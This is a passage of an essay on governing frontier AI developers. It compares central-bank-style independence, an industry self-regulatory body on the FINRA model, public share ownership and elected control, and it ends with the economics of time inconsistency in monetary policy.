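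The bill would also give the verifiers' government overseers little independence. The commerce secretary would appoint an under secretary for AI security, who would have no fixed term and would not need Senate confirmation. The secretary, whom the president can dismiss, would decide on emergency orders. Bank supervision has some precedent for this, because the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency is part of the Treasury. The arrangement avoids the constitutional problem that *Slaughter* created for Lumiere's commission, but it leaves examiners exposed to the political pressure that worries Wilkins.

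Congress has not passed the bill, and its sponsors are rewriting it. The original text would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan released a summary, but not the full text, of a version that would let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Unless the bill passes before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that it is still unclear what AI legislation the party will pursue.

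### Private banks also create money

The contrast between public money and private models is less sharp than it appears, because commercial banks create most of the money people use. When a bank lends someone $300,000 to buy a house, it creates a new deposit rather than handing over another customer's savings, and the buyer uses that deposit to pay the seller. Interest rates and supervision influence how much banks lend, but the banks decide whom to lend to.

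A country can control something as important as money while leaving much of it in private hands. But central banks have power over banks that no AI overseer has over developers, because a bank that lost its account at the central bank would struggle to operate. The closest substitute in Wills's plan is the legal right to train large models. A developer that lost this right would break the law by training them, but its chips would still work.

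Even central banks have not always been publicly owned. Private investors founded the Bank of England in 1694 to lend money to the government, and shareholders owned it until Parliament nationalised it in 1946. By then the Bank had been setting interest rates and lending in financial panics for generations. It was slow to accept any duty to the public. In 1873 the journalist Walter Bagehot was still trying to persuade its directors that they had a duty to hold reserves for the whole banking system, an idea that a former governor had attacked as mischievous.

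Like the Bank of England, AI companies could take on public duties while their shareholders kept their shares. The Bank is an imperfect precedent, though, because its privileges came from state charters, and Parliament could change the terms when a charter came up for renewal. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such charter, but requiring a licence to train frontier models would give governments a similar opportunity to set conditions.

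### If the public owned half the companies

Another response is to take away some of the private owners' power. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders released a bill that would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. The companies would pay in shares, which would go into a public fund worth nearly $7 trillion by his estimate. A seven-member commission, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares. The bill directs the commission to "block decisions that hurt the American people", according to a summary obtained by AP.

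Owners can intervene earlier than the secretary could under the FRONTIER Act, because they do not have to prove that a catastrophe is imminent before they ask a company to slow down. A fund that owned half of every leading developer would also have less reason to want them to race, since one company's gain would often be another's loss. But shareholders do not normally decide when a product comes out. They elect directors, who choose a chief executive, so the commission's influence over any particular model would be indirect. The commission would still need examiners to find out what the company had built.

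Ownership would also give the commission a financial interest in the companies it was meant to restrain. The fund could pay out 5 percent of the value of its shares each year, or about $350 billion on Sanders's estimate, partly as payments of around $1,000 to every American. It could not sell its shares, and Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders expects the money to come from company dividends, although he admits that many AI firms are not yet profitable. Other shareholders would own the other half of the companies, so total dividends would have to reach about $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion. A commissioner who held back a profitable model would risk cutting a payment that voters had come to expect.

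Congress could reduce this conflict by giving the shares to one body and supervision to another. Britain did this after 2008, when a separate company managed the government's majority stake in the Royal Bank of Scotland and the financial regulator supervised the bank. With the roles split, examiners would not have to raise money for the fund, though the same politicians might still put pressure on both bodies.

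According to Roll Call, the bill was unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. The Democratic victories in November improve the chances of a new version, but Sanders would still need much wider support. President Trump has shown interest in public stakes in AI companies, though not in stakes as large as 50 percent.

### Model weights that nobody can recall

Supervising a firm works only while the firm controls the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, pass it on, or change it, for example by retraining it to remove safeguards. An order to the original developer would not delete copies that others already have.

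Developers cannot recall a model's weights once they have published them, and money has no real equivalent of this problem. If the Fed cuts interest rates too far, it can raise them again at its next meeting, and it can remove base money from the banking system by selling bonds. Shops and banks can refuse a forged banknote, but a copied set of weights works exactly as well as the original. A bank supervisor can close a failing bank and sell its loans, but if an AI supervisor closed a developer that had published its weights, the model would remain in use.

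The FRONTIER Act reflects this limit. An emergency order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew about the order and acted together with them. A stranger who had downloaded the weights a week earlier would probably fall outside it. The order would cover modified versions of the model, but only those held by people it bound. The government could ask cloud companies not to host dangerous copies, which would make the largest models harder to use but do little about smaller ones that run on private machines.

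A supervisor would therefore have to find the danger before the developer released the weights, and protect the weights from theft until then. The FRONTIER Act would require a public report on a new model's risks by the time the model is released, so a developer could publish the report and the weights on the same day. The secretary could prevent the release only if the secretary learned of it in time and judged that a catastrophe was imminent. Wills's supervisors could delay it on weaker evidence, which is a strong argument for giving them that power over open releases in particular.

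## The case for an industry-funded body under government supervision

A public supervisor would have to hire people who understand frontier models, and in the United States its leaders would now answer to the president. Some AI executives and legal scholars think a self-regulatory organisation could ease both problems. Most of their proposals copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers.

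### How FINRA works

A brokerage firm must join FINRA before it can trade securities, so it cannot avoid a rule it dislikes by leaving. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms. According to *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026), industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as that of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the government agency that oversees FINRA.

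FINRA writes detailed rules on fraud, record-keeping, the treatment of customers and similar matters. Minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes first need public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. FINRA also examines its members and can fine them, suspend them or permanently bar them from the business. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

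The SEC did not always have this much control. In the 1930s the industry was meant to lead while the government kept a loaded shotgun behind the door, in a phrase the Cato Institute (2026) quotes. Self-regulators left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to change their rules, write its own and enforce the law directly. Courts have also pushed for more SEC control. In 2024 a federal appeals court objected that FINRA could expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a lower court rejected a broader challenge, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd*.

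### Four versions for AI

Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed in April 2026 that Congress require every frontier developer to join such a body. He would build it from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that most leading developers already belong to. If a model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to run further tests before releasing it. If the developer released it without those tests, the Forum could suspend the model and impose a fine. Thomas's main reason for compulsory membership is that a company that spends longer on safety currently loses customers to rivals that don't, and a rule that binds all of them would remove that disadvantage.

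Three months later, Thomas filled in the details in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) and dropped his earlier idea of a board seat for each company. Developers would instead elect a minority of the board, with two or three fewer seats than the independent directors. Only the board could remove its members. The supervisor would be an agency in the Commerce Department, built around the government's existing testing centre. The agency could tell the body to propose a rule on a given topic by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the response was inadequate. The tests would also cover models that a company used only internally.

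Google adopted the structure in June but would start with much milder oversight. Under Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), professional audit firms would check once a year whether a developer had followed its own published safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass easily. The auditors would see a predefined set of documents, the company could address problems before the report became final, and the report would go confidentially to the new body. Google would add audits against common technical standards once those standards exist.

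Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put more weight on testing models. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he suggested in July that developers voluntarily share new models with a standards body up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the American market. The body would eventually write its own secret tests, so that developers could not train their models to pass them. It might also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

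Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the idea and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency that, from its first day, could block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

The fourth version came from inside the government. Days after Hassabis published his essay, Eastland and Cook reported for Bloomberg that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would resemble FINRA and report to the SEC. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that Bessent had become more involved in AI policy after banks warned that advanced models could threaten the payment systems they depend on. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but President Trump had not yet seen it. It was unclear what tests the regulator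 would require, who would fund it, or what the SEC would do.

The plan seems to have stalled. In September Bessent told a House committee that the administration had spent six months on an AI framework, and he warned against letting the large developers capture their regulator, according to Yeni Safak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. Later that month the White House released a voluntary accord that created no regulator. At the start of December, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) still listed a FINRA for AI among the ideas people had floated.

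### Pay, speed and the president

Thomas concedes that Congress could give an ordinary agency most of the same advantages by letting it charge the industry, pay market salaries and skip the usual rule-making procedures. But he argues that Congress has done this repeatedly for self-regulatory organisations and never for a government regulator. He puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, so the whole $10 million budget of the government's testing centre would pay for ten.

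Speed matters because developers can make a test obsolete within months. A body with FINRA's fast track could replace the test immediately, and the supervisor could object afterwards.

The argument about the president directly challenges the central bank design. Even after *Slaughter*, the president cannot fire the directors of a private nonprofit. Thomas therefore relies on the private board for independence, and assumes that the supervising agency will follow the politics of whichever party is in power.

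In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, makes the same point about agencies but wants a different kind of private body. He proposes an independent board to write safety standards and a corps of auditors to check that developers meet them. His model is accounting. In 1973 the profession set up a committee to write international standards, but the SEC refused to recognise the standards until the committee became more independent. From 2001 the members of its successor board worked full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Securities regulators later gained a veto over appointments, but no other power over the board. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the board's standards.

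Gadinis's board would be further from the industry than Thomas's, since its members could not also work for the companies. But accounting standards bind companies because governments enforce them, and a president who disliked an AI standard could discourage agencies from requiring it. The accountants also reformed their committee under pressure from the SEC, a government agency.

Thomas's board would also need a government supervisor to approve every new rule, because courts do not let a private body make binding rules without official approval. The supervisor would also approve the budget and could veto new directors. Thomas would limit this power by requiring the supervisor to give reasons that a court could review. A president could still obstruct the board, but doing so would be harder than firing an official.

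The way directors are appointed could also create legal problems. Google cites the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms, as a precedent. Congress created it as a private nonprofit but had the SEC appoint its members. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated those members as government officers and struck down part of their protection from removal. Thomas suggests that Congress might name the first independent directors of an AI body, which could invite a similar challenge.

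### Whether the companies would capture it

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, think a body like FINRA could work. Their main worry, which Hughes raised about hired verifiers, is that companies would be paying for their own evaluation. A majority of public directors may not be enough, because those directors can develop conflicts of interest too. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would therefore keep industry money away from the people who decide what counts as safe. Companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and institutions such as RAND, a research organisation with long experience of classified work, would run the evaluations.

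Thomas proposes charging the companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. No single developer could then threaten to withdraw its money. This protection is limited, because Google and Microsoft both sell computing power and build advanced models.

Nguyen and colleagues also point out that a body with every developer's unreleased models would be a prime target for spies, and that some of its findings would be national secrets. Google proposes that the staff hold security clearances. But the executive branch grants clearances and can revoke them, so this would give the president some influence over who could do the most sensitive work.

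Graham Steele, a former Treasury official now at the Roosevelt Institute, argues that self-regulation can be a small part of a wider regulatory system but cannot replace it. Ramzanali and Lenhart, who quote him, note that FINRA operates under SEC oversight and enforces securities laws that Congress has built up over nearly a century. No comparable federal law or agency governs AI developers. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency with rules on safety testing, competition and data.

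Thomas largely agrees that a law is needed, since his plan requires a statute, compulsory membership and a supervisor with power to act alone. He disagrees about how much Congress must settle in advance. A statute full of technical requirements could soon be out of date, so he would have Congress create the institution and leave the details to the people who understand them. Hassabis's standards body would begin with voluntary reviews and no power to stop a release, so Steele's objection is harder for him to answer.

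FINRA's record is also disputed. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, sees little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately, even with the SEC's help. Thomas replies that the SEC has repeatedly judged that the benefits outweigh the weaknesses. He adds that the fraudster Bernie Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers, while an AI body would have perhaps a dozen members to watch.

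A dozen companies would also find it easier to collude. In 1994 researchers found that Nasdaq dealers were avoiding certain price quotes, which increased their profit on each trade. FINRA's predecessor was responsible for policing them. Thomas cites this scandal as one that led to reform, because the SEC then required more public representation on boards. AI companies might similarly agree to adopt only tests that every member's models already pass. Thomas expects rivalry to make this less likely, since each developer wants the others examined closely. If they did so anyway, the supervisor could impose a tougher rule.

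### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 has almost none of FINRA's structure. It is one page long and adds no legal duties. Each of the six companies promised to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and to keep those models from hacking into other systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies also promised that internal teams and outside auditors would check these controls and report to board committees.

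Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single way of testing models. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and two companies could pass quite different tests. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards. Thomas thinks rivals need an exemption from antitrust law to coordinate on safety, and a voluntary accord cannot give them one. He had suggested that the president sponsor an agreement under the Defense Production Act, which could provide the exemption without a new law.

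On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027. Administration officials have since met the signatories. It is too early to judge the audits, because the deadline for hiring auditors is the end of December. The accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law as the technology develops, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

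### The price of distance from the president

A supervised industry body would be less independent of the companies, but it would have more expertise and more independence from the president. Under Thomas's rule, each new independent director would need majority support from both the independent directors and those elected by developers. On a board with seven independent directors and five industry directors, for example, three industry directors could block any candidate. Lumiere would give developers no such veto over his commissioners, but the president could probably fire all of them.

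The body would also be less independent of the president whenever the supervising agency stepped in. If the companies wrote weak rules, correcting them would fall to an agency whose head the president can dismiss. Congress could limit the agency's power to rewrite the rules, but the public would then depend more on directors whom the companies had helped to choose.

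## The case for keeping AI oversight under elected control

A commission built like the Fed and a board that developers help to elect would both take decisions about AI away from officials whom voters can remove. Defenders of elected control think this counts against both designs, however expert the members are. Because a dangerous model could harm people who never use it, these defenders want whoever accepts that risk on the public's behalf to answer to voters.

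Elections matter most after a failure. In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues that citizens who can vote out a bad government can keep their faith in the system of government itself. They can't vote out an independent agency that fails, and Tucker thinks this slowly wears away trust in government unless the agency rests on widely understood principles. Suppose an AI commission certified a model that later helped someone poison a city's water. The commissioners might have ten years left in their terms, and the politicians who created the commission might have retired.

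*The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy* (2020), by the political theorist Jens van 't Klooster, gives two more reasons to start from elected control. Elected governments hear from a wide range of people through parties and public debate, while specialist bodies mostly hear from other specialists. Politicians also need a stable coalition of voters, which forces them to consider interests that unelected officials could ignore. A panel of engineers would understand a new AI model far better than most senators, but would hear less often from call-centre workers who expect to lose their jobs to the model.

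### Tucker's conditions for an independent agency

Tucker still wants independent central banks, so he proposes seven conditions for judging which decisions politicians may safely delegate. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints them in full. Four matter most for AI. Legislators must be able to state the agency's goal and monitor progress towards it. The public's preferences must be reasonably settled. Politicians must struggle to keep a commitment that the agency could keep for them. And the agency must not make large choices about society's values or who gains and loses. The other three conditions concern whether the agency's tools work, whether the legislature can oversee it, and whether its officials care enough about their reputations to stick to the goal.

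The need for expertise is not a reason to make an agency independent. As Tucker explains in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, experts can publish advice and leave the decision to politicians.

The goal of monetary policy is fairly easy to monitor, because anyone can compare inflation with a target of 2 percent. Even with a perfect measurement of AI risk, an overseer would still have to decide how much risk is too much, because Congress has not chosen a level.

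Public preferences about inflation are also fairly settled. Tucker observes that nobody seriously campaigns for high and volatile inflation or for more financial crises, whereas people are badly divided over environmental policy. This agreement may matter more than a central bank's legal independence. According to the Mercatus Center's *The Myth of Central Bank Independence*, Japan's central bank was among the least independent in the world on paper, yet kept prices stable until the 1990s. The study suggests that price stability depends partly on how much a society cares about it.

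People agree that an AI-assisted epidemic would be bad, but they disagree sharply about what to give up to avoid one. In this respect, AI policy looks more like environmental policy than inflation policy. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies have called for more regulation. Vice President JD Vance responded that the companies' request for rules felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails*.

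The argument that AI oversight has a commitment problem, which the next section examines, is stronger, since a politician who promises caution may regret it when a popular model is ready. But Tucker thinks a commitment problem is not enough reason to delegate, because almost every part of government has one. He points out that Blinder's argument for extending central bank independence to other fields could justify delegating nearly everything. Tax policy suffers from short-term thinking too, but voters want elected politicians to decide who pays.

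Some AI proposals copy existing agencies, so Tucker's judgments of those agencies also matter here. He calls bank supervision a "trust us" regime. Its aims are usually vague, and supervisors insist that they cannot publish what they know about a bank, so legislators can't judge their work until a bank fails. Legislators would have the same difficulty judging an AI supervisor with access to companies' secrets. Tucker thinks it is right that the Securities and Exchange Commission lacks full independence, because it has to trade off competing values.

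Giving independence to an agency that cannot meet the conditions may also harm other agencies. The American Interest's *Unelected Power* (2018), a review of Tucker's book, warns that Congress sometimes delegates a conflict and pretends to have solved it, which harms the legitimacy of agencies with a better case for independence. An AI commission that had the Fed's protections and made unpopular choices could give the Fed's critics new arguments. Politicians might also take over AI themselves. *A simple model of AI governance*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, favours giving government some control to avoid this. Its author trusts private companies with advanced AI more than the government, but expects a government that feels shut out to seize the whole industry.

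### The value choices in overseeing AI

Tucker's condition about values and distribution is the hardest for AI oversight to meet. Even defining a catastrophe requires a value judgment. No experiment could show that the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries is better than 5 or 500. A higher threshold gives developers and their customers more freedom but offers less protection to potential victims, who may be different people.

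An overseer might also decide who can use a restricted model. Under the executive order of June 2026, "trusted partners" would receive some models early. Suppose a model is very good at finding flaws in software. Banks and power companies with early access could repair their systems before criminals got a similar model, while a small hospital without it would stay exposed. Officials could also give the model to the police or intelligence agencies, which might use it to watch their critics. Tucker's conditions bar independent agencies from making decisions that materially shift political power, as this one would.

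Publishing a model's weights spreads power. A university in a poor country or a criminal could then run the model without paying an American company or asking its permission. Two people could read the same test results and disagree about whether to publish the weights because one mainly fears terrorism and the other mainly fears a few companies controlling AI.

Debelle and Fischer wanted to let politicians decide how fast to bring inflation down, and choosing how fast AI development should go is a similar decision. A patient with an incurable disease could gain a lot from rapid progress and may not live to see the long-term dangers, while a healthy 20-year-old has more years to lose if something goes badly wrong. President Trump has also raised national rivalry, implying that only China would benefit from a slowdown.

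A model that translates as well as a professional makes translation cheaper for everyone but takes income from translators. An overseer could count that lost income as a harm or ignore it, and its mandate would have to specify which. Barack Obama has urged Democrats to develop a framework for AI that covers employment as well as safety and children's well-being, according to EURweb's *Trump Says He's the AI Guardrail*. Interest rates also affect employment, but a central bank can't use them to target a single occupation such as translation.

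### Two people who agree on the facts

People can disagree about releasing a model even if they agree on every probability. Suppose a company has built a model that speeds up medical research. It can release the model now or spend another year on safeguards. Anna and Ben agree that releasing it now would save 2,000 lives through earlier treatments. They also agree that it would create a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone would use the model to start an epidemic that kills a million people, and that the extra year would remove this danger.

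On average, the epidemic risk causes 1,000 deaths (one million divided by 1,000). Anna counts every life equally, so she would release the model because it saves 2,000 lives. Ben thinks exposing people to a new danger is worse than failing to cure an existing disease, and he gives each epidemic death three times the weight. For him the risk counts as 3,000 deaths against 2,000 lives saved, so he would wait.

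Further testing might settle their argument, since Anna would change her mind if the chance of an epidemic turned out to be higher than 1 in 500, and Ben would agree to the release if it turned out to be lower than 1 in 1,500. If the chance is between those two figures, testing can't settle it, because they disagree about what matters. A commission that chose between them would be making a moral decision for everyone else.

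### Central bankers make political choices too

Central bankers face disagreements like this one. After the Brexit vote in 2016, the pound fell and the Bank of England expected inflation to rise above the government's target. According to van 't Klooster, the Bank accepted the inflation rather than raise interest rates, arguing that higher rates would increase unemployment by 250,000. Germany's Bundesbank had made the opposite choice after reunification and caused a deep recession.

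Choices like these led the economist Joseph Stiglitz, in *Central Banking in a Democratic Society* (1998), to call for more democracy in choosing central bankers and for governing bodies that better represent society. In a later article, *Too important for bankers*, he wrote that monetary policy might be a technical matter if central bankers only did things like choosing software for clearing payments.

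Criticism grew after the 2008 financial crisis, when central banks began buying many more kinds of assets. The European Central Bank (ECB) had spent €2.6 trillion on bonds by the end of 2018. Van 't Klooster notes that such purchases raise the value of financial assets, most of which belong to a small share of households. The ECB also bought corporate bonds, including those of oil and gas firms, carmakers and the airline Ryanair, but none from sustainable energy companies.

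On the political right, Katz and Miran object to the Fed's purchases of mortgage-backed securities, which made home loans cheaper. They see the purchases as the government favouring one group of borrowers over others. The Fed was still buying the securities in 2022, after house prices had risen 20 percent in a year.

In her 2024 book *Our Money*, Leah Downey wants the legislature to guide monetary policy continuously. Just Money's *Current Scholarship* summarises her aim as using experts without being ruled by them. Congress might, for example, make credit cheaper for mortgages and more expensive for private equity. Chris Hughes, who wants expert examiners inside AI companies, rejects this approach to the Fed in *Banking on Democracy*. He points out that Congress has changed the Fed's powers many times since 1980, and argues that legislators have too many other problems to manage the details.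 In *Should Politicians Control the Money Supply?*, a review of *Our Money*, Pino (2025) notes that every developed country has moved monetary policy further from politics over time.

These critics weaken the idea that central bankers only apply technical knowledge, but few of them want to end central bank independence. Dietsch (2019), in *Independent Agencies, Distribution, and Legitimacy*, argues that a strict ban on distributional choices would require ending that independence, which he thinks would be as bad as leaving those choices unchecked. Van ’t Klooster rejects the principle that unelected officials should never have the last word on political questions. Applied consistently, it would also rule out independent competition authorities and stop governments from leaving the conduct of wars to generals. He would let an elected government delegate if it can show that better policy makes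 up for the lost control. He notes in *Central Banks* that at least 78 national constitutions mention the central bank's status, which means that many countries have judged the subject important enough to settle at the highest level.

Democracies can therefore live with officials who make some political choices, but this argument is weaker for an AI commission than for a central bank. A change in interest rates affects the whole economy, and complaints about central banks are strongest where they picked particular beneficiaries, as the ECB did when it bought Ryanair's bonds. An AI commission would make decisions about individual companies and their customers from its first day.

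### Congress or the president

In the United States, elected control could mean control by Congress or by the president. On 14 September 2026, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He added that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, according to The New Daily's *Trump* (2026). EURweb interprets this as a rejection of substantially more regulation, though Trump accepts that the government may act against companies. Former Vice President Kamala Harris, by contrast, called for new legislation and a federal oversight body.

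*All Hail the Superior Intelligence?* (Cash, 2026) asks why Trump seems to believe that he alone should govern AI. That position has some democratic merit. Voters across the country choose the president, who can act within hours and cannot easily blame anyone else for the result. But the Constitution bars Trump from winning a third term, so voters can punish only his party if he misjudges a model. A president can also decide in private after hearing only from allies, and a company that wants a favour need persuade only one person. In Congress, the opposition has seats and can force a public argument. Supporters who trust Trump's judgement would also have to accept a successor with the same freedom.

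The democratic case is therefore stronger for control by Congress than for presidential discretion, but Congress can easily lose control. If it gives broad powers to an agency whose leaders the president can fire, it needs a new law to take them back. The president can veto that law, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Congress can protect itself by granting narrow powers at the start. For instance, it could ban publishing the weights of certain dangerous models until it passes a law allowing their publication.

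Annual budgets also give Congress some leverage. Tucker says the SEC has to pay attention to shifts of opinion in Congress because Congress votes on its funding every year. An AI agency modelled on the SEC would therefore fit the democratic case better than one modelled on the Fed. Since *Slaughter*, however, the president could probably dismiss the agency's members at will, so they might fear the White House more than a budget committee.

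Katz and Miran propose dividing control of the Fed between the president and state governors. The president could dismiss Fed governors at will, but the leaders of the 12 regional Reserve Banks could outvote the 7 Fed governors on interest rates. State governors would choose the boards that appoint those leaders, and the Fed's board would have to approve each leader. The president could fire the regional leaders but could not pick their replacements. An AI agency with members chosen through the states might work similarly. The president could still dismiss them, as *Slaughter* requires, but courts might object to the method of appointment.

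Legislative and executive control differ less in parliamentary systems. British ministers need the support of a majority in the House of Commons, and the UK AI Security Institute is part of a ministry, so members of Parliament can question the minister responsible for its work.

### If the law set the acceptable risk

Supporters of an independent agency can reasonably reply that politicians could set the acceptable level of risk in law and the agency would only apply it. The agency would then have instrument independence without goal independence, like the Bank of England. Tucker recommends something similar for financial stability, with politicians deciding or approving how resilient the banking system should be. According to Money and Banking, he has suggested that a law could limit how often a crisis like that of 2008 should be expected.

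A law like this could settle the argument between Anna and Ben. If Congress set the limit for an epidemic on that scale at 1 in 1,500, the agency would hold the model back, because the model's risk is 1 in 1,000. Congress would have made the moral decision, and anyone who agreed with Anna could campaign to change the limit.

In real cases, the agency would have more to decide. Five competent teams might estimate a model's risk at anywhere from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 500. The agency might approve the model if it used the average estimate, but it would refuse if it used the highest. Congress could tell it to use the highest credible estimate, but someone would still have to judge which estimates were credible.

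A fixed limit also does not account for benefits, so the same limit applies to a model that would save 200,000 lives and one that would save 2,000. If Congress lets the agency make exceptions for especially useful models, the agency will again have to weigh lives against risks.

Risks also add up across models. If ten models each carried a separate 1 in 1,500 chance of causing an epidemic, the combined chance would be about 1 in 150. Congress could cap the total instead, but then the agency would have to divide the permitted risk among companies, and each way of doing so would benefit different ones. It might favour whoever applied first, or the most useful models, or it might auction the right to release, which would suit the richest developers. A limit on catastrophic risk also would not address translators' jobs or which hospitals should get early access.

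Congress may not want to choose a number, since few politicians would want to vote for an acceptable number of deaths. Tucker argues that Congress has strong incentives to delegate without setting clear goals. The law on air pollution, for example, requires the Environmental Protection Agency to protect public health with an "adequate margin of safety", which leaves the agency to decide what is adequate. An AI law with similar wording would give the overseer the decision that this reply is meant to leave to politicians.

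The reply works better for narrower tasks. Congress could forbid developers to publish the weights of any model that gives an untrained person substantial help in making certain pathogens, and let protected experts judge whether a model does so. Elected politicians would still decide on exceptions, access and the overall pace of development. Tucker would allow politicians to override an agency if the law spells out the power and they disclose each use to the legislature and the public.

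The experts would still have some political influence. Van ’t Klooster notes that inconclusive evidence is often hard to communicate in a value-neutral way. A president would find it easier to approve a model if the experts called a 1 in 1,000 chance of an epidemic "remote" than if they gave the expected number of deaths.

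## Whether governments can keep their promises on AI safety

A government can sincerely promise to keep unsafe AI models off the market and still approve one later. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. It arises when the best policy to announce in advance is no longer the best one to carry out once others have acted on the announcement. The main theoretical argument for independent central banks is based on this problem. Supporters of an independent AI overseer make the same argument, but it applies to AI only under fairly narrow conditions.

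*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of houses on a flood plain. Suppose the best outcome is that nobody builds there. If people believed the government would never pay for dams and levees, they would live somewhere else. But they know that once the houses exist, the government will find it worthwhile to protect them. So they build, and the army's engineers later build the levees.

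The problem doesn't require anyone to be short-sighted or corrupt. Kydland and Prescott assume that everyone agrees on what is good for society and that the government considers the whole future. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, notes that the problem can arise even in a society of identical households. It arises because the houses are already built when the government decides about the levees, so the government has no reason to consider how people's expectations led them to build.

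Patents involve a similar problem, with a reward instead of a threat. Once an invention exists, society would gain most by letting everyone copy it. But inventors would invent less if they expected this, so governments commit to patents in advance.

### Why a promise of zero inflation fails

Employers and workers agree on wages before they know what inflation will be. If prices then rise faster than they expected, labour becomes cheaper for companies, which hire more people and produce more. A government can therefore raise output for a while by causing unexpected inflation.

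Write π for inflation and πᵉ for the inflation people expect, and suppose output exceeds its normal level by π − πᵉ. The government would like output to be k above normal. Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, explain why it might: taxes and unemployment benefits keep employment below the efficient level. In a simplified version of their model, the government tries to make this loss as small as possible:

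½π² + ½λ(π − πᵉ − k)²

The number λ measures how much the government cares about output compared with inflation, and k is how far above normal it wants output to be. Let λ be 0.5 and k be 4. If inflation is zero and everyone expects zero, output is normal and the loss is ½ × 0.5 × 4² = 4.

Once employers and workers have agreed on wages, however, the government can do better by breaking its promise. With πᵉ fixed, the loss is smallest when π = λ(πᵉ + k)/(1 + λ). If people expect zero inflation, the loss is smallest at 1.33 percent inflation, where it is 2.67 instead of 4.

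Employers and workers can do the same calculation, so they will expect a rate that the government has no reason to exceed, rather than zero. Putting πᵉ = π into the formula gives π = λk, or 2 percent. Nobody is surprised, so output returns to normal, and the country has 2 percent inflation with no gain in output. The loss is now ½ × 2² + 4 = 6.

The government can't easily get out of this position, because delivering zero inflation while people still expected 2 percent would push output to 2 below normal and raise the loss to 9. A binding rule that kept inflation at zero, and that people believed, would reduce the loss to 4.

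### Rogoff's unusually cautious official

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed a different remedy. The government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation, relative to unemployment, more than the public does, and lets that person decide. In the example, an official with a λ of 0.25 would produce inflation of only 1 percent. The public's loss, measured with its own λ of 0.5, would fall from 6 to 4.5. An official who cared only about inflation would reduce that loss to 4.

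But that official would handle a crisis badly. Suppose an oil shortage would cut output by 3 percent if inflation didn't change. The public would accept an extra point of inflation to limit the fall to 2 percent. The official with a λ of 0.25 would let output fall by 2.4 percent, and the one who cared only about inflation would let it fall by 3 percent. Rogoff concluded that the ideal official puts a large but finite weight on inflation.

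A well-chosen inflation target can work even better. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* shows that, under some conditions, the government can appoint someone with ordinary preferences and set the target below the inflation rate it wants. In the paper's example, a target of minus 2 percent would produce zero inflation, and the official would still respond to an oil shortage as the public would wish. Debelle and Fischer mention another version, by Susanne Lohmann, in which the government can overrule the cautious official but suffers some loss by doing so. The central bank then responds more than proportionally to large shocks.

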